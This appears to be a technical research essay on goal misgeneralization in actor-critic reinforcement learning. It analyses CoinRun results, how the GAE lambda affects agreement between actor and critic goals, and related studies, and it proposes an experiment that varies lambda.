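Koch and colleagues next made the end wall passable. An actor with the critic's goal should stay at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction peaked at about the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The researchers conclude that the critic's goal was to get to the wall, a non-robust proxy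 for getting the coin, and that the actor's goal was to move right, a non-robust proxy for the critic's goal.

The 114 cases are episodes, not separately trained agents, so they show how reliably a trained agent does this, not how often training produces such an agent. The single step through the wall is also weaker evidence of conflicting goals than it seems. In training, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent touched the coin, and one more step to the right earned the reward, so an actor that followed the critic's predictions could reasonably take that step. The conflict appears afterward, when the agent kept going even though no reward had come and the critic's predictions had dropped.

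It is also debatable whether "move right" is a goal. A blind program that moves right gets the coin almost as often as the trained agent, so the behaviour that takes the actor through the wall may be closer to a habit than a goal. The actor and critic would still conflict, because the actor would be doing something that the critic's predictions don't favour.

### The argument from lambda

Training used λ = 0.95, γ = 0.999 and rollouts of 256 steps. The actor and critic were small networks on top of shared convolutional layers, so both worked from the same image features.

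One might expect a λ below 1 to have prevented the disagreement between actor and critic, because it turns the critic's predictions into extra rewards. The actor would then learn to seek the states that the critic rates highly, and a gap between their goals would suggest that λ was close to 1.

At the CoinRun settings, the weights on the critic's errors at later states add up to

γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) = 0.04995/0.05095 ≈ 0.98

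when many steps remain, and about two thirds of this weight falls on the next 20 states. A coin 100 steps away contributes its reward to an action's score with a weight of about 0.6%. For most of a level, then, the actor learned almost entirely from the critic. If the argument worked anywhere, it should have worked here, and the two still ended up with different goals.

The argument fails because an advantage estimate contains the critic's predictions only for states that the agent actually reached. In training, the wall was solid and the level ended at the coin, so the agent never saw what lay beyond. The critic's low ratings for that region therefore never entered any advantage estimate, whatever the value of λ. When the agent got there, the actor and critic were both extrapolating from what they had learned on ordinary levels.

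The actor and critic learned different things on the training levels because they were trained for different tasks. With γ = 0.999, each wasted step reduces the coin's discounted value by about 0.1%, so moving right had a small advantage over standing still almost everywhere. An actor that favours moving right fits that signal nearly as well as one that looks for the coin. The critic had to predict future reward, which depends on how much of the level is left and what dangers it holds, and the end wall is an excellent clue to that reward. Both rules worked well on the training levels, and they conflicted only when the end wall had an opening.

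### Four cases with separate networks

A thought experiment in which the actor and critic share no layers isolates the effect of λ. Each level of a game has two doors. In training, the right-hand door is always blue and leads to a path worth 9 on average, while the left-hand door is always red and leads to a path worth 6. On new levels the colours are swapped. Each network may have learned to tell the doors apart by colour or by side, and it would behave the same on the training levels either way.

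If the critic's predictions are accurate on the training levels, the actor learns to take the right-hand blue door at both λ = 0 and λ = 1. At λ = 0 it compares the critic's predictions of 9 and 6, and at λ = 1 it compares sampled returns that average 9 and 6.

Now suppose the critic overrates the red path at 9.5 and the agent's own visits don't correct the error. At λ = 0 the actor learns to take the left-hand red door. At λ = 1 it still learns to take the right-hand blue one, even though the critic ranks the red path higher.

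| Critic on the training levels | λ | Door the actor learns to take | New levels, both networks use the same cue | New levels, the networks use different cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | Right-hand, blue | Agree | Disagree |
| Right | 1 | Right-hand, blue | Agree | Disagree |
| Wrong | 0 | Left-hand, red | Agree | Disagree |
| Wrong | 1 | Right-hand, blue | Disagree | Agree |

When the critic is right, λ makes no difference to the last two columns, because the expected updates are the same for every λ and only their noise changes. That noise might lead the actor to follow one cue or the other, but there is no reason it should favour the critic's cue.

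When the critic is wrong, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 can either create or remove a disagreement between actor and critic on new levels. In the last row, they use different cues and disagree on every training level, but they agree when the colours are swapped. This agreement is a coincidence, so it isn't evidence that they share a goal.

CoinRun fits the rows where the critic is right. The critic's high predictions at the end of a level were accurate as long as a coin was always there, and the actor and critic relied on different cues. On this account, the same disagreement could have arisen at λ = 0 or λ = 1.

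Koch and colleagues also remark that such differences could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. They say this only in a figure caption and didn't test it, but the table supports it. Even a critic that was also right on the new levels would not help, because the actor learned only from the critic's predictions for the training levels.

Another of the team's environments shows how training with an accurate critic could produce a habit that fails later. In mazes with twice as many chests as keys, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. The team didn't examine the critic there, but an accurate one would have assigned a higher value to states after the agent picked up a key, because keys were scarce and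 each opened a chest. The actor would get credit for a key immediately through the critic at λ = 0, and when the chest opened at λ = 1. The average credit would be the same, so the actor would learn the same habit of collecting keys, which is unhelpful when keys are plentiful.

### Why the two networks learn different cues

Choosing an action and predicting a value require different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent accepts or rejects each part, earning more for a correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. It only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its future reward, so a network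 that kept only what the critic needs couldn't choose the right action.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example from the game Ninja. Two levels open with the same situation, one against a black background and the other against blue, but one level is much shorter. The same first move is sensible in both, but an accurate critic must value them differently because the reward is closer in the shorter one. Only their looks distinguish them in the opening scene. Training therefore pushes the critic to learn details of individual levels that the actor doesn't need.

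Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and compared agents whose actor and critic were separate networks with agents whose actor and critic shared layers. The separate actor's features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features did, and the separate critic's contained 35% more. The separate actor's features also contained 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the separate critic's contained 48% less. This specialization appeared in all three algorithms they studied.

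When the actor and critic have separate networks and optimizers, the advantage estimate is the only link between them. Garcin and colleagues studied how the critic affects the actor through this link. When they gave the critic an additional training objective, the actor's features often changed in the same direction, though less. One explanation is that the actor learns to extract the same information as the critic. Another is that the critic changes which actions the agent learns, and so which states it visits, and those states contain more of the information the critic extracts.

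The evidence favoured a change in states as the explanation. The actor's network extracted about the same share of the available information, but the states contained more of it. So in PPO the critic influenced which states the agent visited without passing on its own way of representing them. This is what one would expect if the critic affects the actor only through states that occur in training.

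They attribute this influence to the critic's role as a baseline. A baseline alone doesn't change the expected update, so the influence must come from the critic's predictions for later states, or from noise and clipping. Repeating the measurement at several values of λ would help distinguish these causes.

The two networks' training methods also differ, which may affect how far each one generalizes. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) analyses a critic that stores one number per state and bootstraps after one step. Errors shared by all states fade at a rate of 1 − γ, while errors that flip sign at every step fade at up to 1 + γ, which is about 2,000 times faster at γ = 0.999. The critic therefore learns sharp differences between neighbouring states long before it learns the broad pattern. A critic trained on sampled returns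 corrects both kinds of error at the same rate. For a critic lambda of 0.95, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 52.

In experiments, networks trained by bootstrapping on tasks with dense rewards generalized less between states than networks trained by policy gradients, and even less than untrained networks. The effect may be weaker for PPO on CoinRun, because each level has a single reward and a critic trained with a lambda of 0.95 bootstraps less than the agents in those experiments.

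Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, came closest to testing λ's effect on generalization, but they varied it only for value functions. They trained networks on recordings of expert play in Atari games and compared the updates from neighbouring states. In Ms. Pac-Man, these updates became more alike as λ approached 1, so learning about one state carried over more to the next. This suggests that the critic's λ affects how it extrapolates. If so, changing a λ shared by both networks would alter both how much the actor depends on the critic and what values the critic predicts for unfamiliar states.

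AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself, does not use GAE or a λ of this kind, but its action and value predictions also contradict each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained it on noughts and crosses, where they could check every legal position. It soon played perfectly, but in many positions its policy picked a winning move while its value output predicted a loss, sometimes with great confidence. The value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited.

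AlphaZero's policy learns from a search that uses the value predictions, so the two are closely linked in training. They can still contradict each other because, as Grupen and colleagues point out, AlphaZero's loss has a term for each but none for their agreement. One of their remedies was to let the program sometimes choose moves by the value output during training, which adds the positions that output favours to the training data. Together with extra training on mirrored and rotated boards, this reduced the contradictions by up to 76%.

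### Rare levels that tell the goals apart

λ can influence the goal an actor ends up with when the training data includes some states where the possible goals conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops anywhere within α of the best possible return, it may stop at that agent.

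This holds for every λ because it concerns how good the final policy is, not how the agent estimated its advantages. One proposed remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so those levels come up often in training. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods misgeneralized less than training on randomly drawn levels, but they still misgeneralized sometimes.

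In CoinRun, agents can learn to seek the coin from few training levels that distinguish it from the end of the level. Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and agents ignored it less often as that share grew. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek it anywhere.

How much an actor learns from such a level does depend on λ. Suppose that the coin lies in the middle of 2% of levels, and the agent has just run past one. Turning back earns 10 after 20 steps. Running on earns nothing, and the level continues for hundreds of steps. The critic, which has learned mostly from the other 98%, judges by position alone. It predicts 5 for the states on the way back and 8 for those ahead. With γ = 1, turning back scores

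5 + 5λ¹⁹

while running on scores about 8 at any λ up to 0.99, because hundreds of predictions of 8 follow. At λ = 0.95, turning back scores 6.9, and the actor learns to ignore the coin. At λ = 0.99, it scores 9.1, and the actor learns to go back. The switch comes at a λ of about 0.973. At λ = 1 with complete episodes, the scores are 10 and 0.

In this situation, a low λ passes the critic's mistaken goal to the actor, while a high λ lets the actor learn the right goal before the critic does. Disagreement between them at high λ is then a good sign, and it should be temporary, as more of these levels teach the critic about coins. But if the rollout stops after 256 steps with the agent still jumping against the wall, the critic's estimate of 8 re-enters the score even at λ = 1, and much of the benefit is lost.

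### An experiment that would vary lambda

No published study appears to have varied λ and then measured whether the actor and critic pursue the same goal on new levels. Such a study could be done on a large scale. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with over 100 different training pipelines and tested each on over 250 unfamiliar environments, to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained. A modified CoinRun would be enough to test the effect of λ.

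One could train agents at actor lambdas of 0, 0.5, 0.95, 0.99 and 1, each with 0, 2 and 6% of coins placed at random. The critic lambda should stay the same, because the results of Bengio and colleagues suggest that changing it would alter how the critic generalizes. The actor and critic should be separate networks, because training the critic could otherwise change the actor through shared layers at any lambda. Rollouts should last until the level ends, which takes at most 1,000 steps in CoinRun. Ten training runs per setting, as in the replication by Shah and colleagues, would make 150 runs. Koch and colleagues needed 30 GPU-hours per run, so 150 runs would take 4,500 hours on a 2017-era graphics processor.

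The main outcome would be how often the actor's most probable action leads to the state with the highest critic value, measured separately on training levels, levels with a passable wall and levels with a moved coin. Grupen and colleagues have a measure that could be used here. They turn the values of the possible next states into action probabilities, giving higher values higher probabilities, and calculate how far the policy departs from them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

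In CoinRun this measure would need rescaling. With a coin worth 10 and γ = 0.999, neighbouring states differ in value by about 0.01, which gives two actions probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975. For an actor that is certain to move right, the divergence is 0.688 if the critic also ranks moving right first and 0.698 if the critic ranks it last. Counting how often the two rankings match would show the difference much more clearly.

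The two accounts make different predictions for agents that never saw a moved coin in training. If λ sets how much the actor takes on the critic's goals, agents trained at λ = 0 should stop at the passable wall, and those trained at λ = 1 should walk through it. If the goals depend on how each network extrapolates, about the same share of agents should walk through at every λ. When training does include a few moved coins, the example of the agent that ran past one suggests that agents trained at a higher λ will need a smaller share of such levels to learn to seek the coin.

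Agents at λ = 0 may also learn the game badly, so a fair comparison would use only agents with similar returns on the training levels. Further runs could replace the critic's predictions with the average result of replaying the game many times from the same state. This would directly test the remark by Koch and colleagues, because if the actor still ignored a moved coin, the critic's errors could not be the cause.
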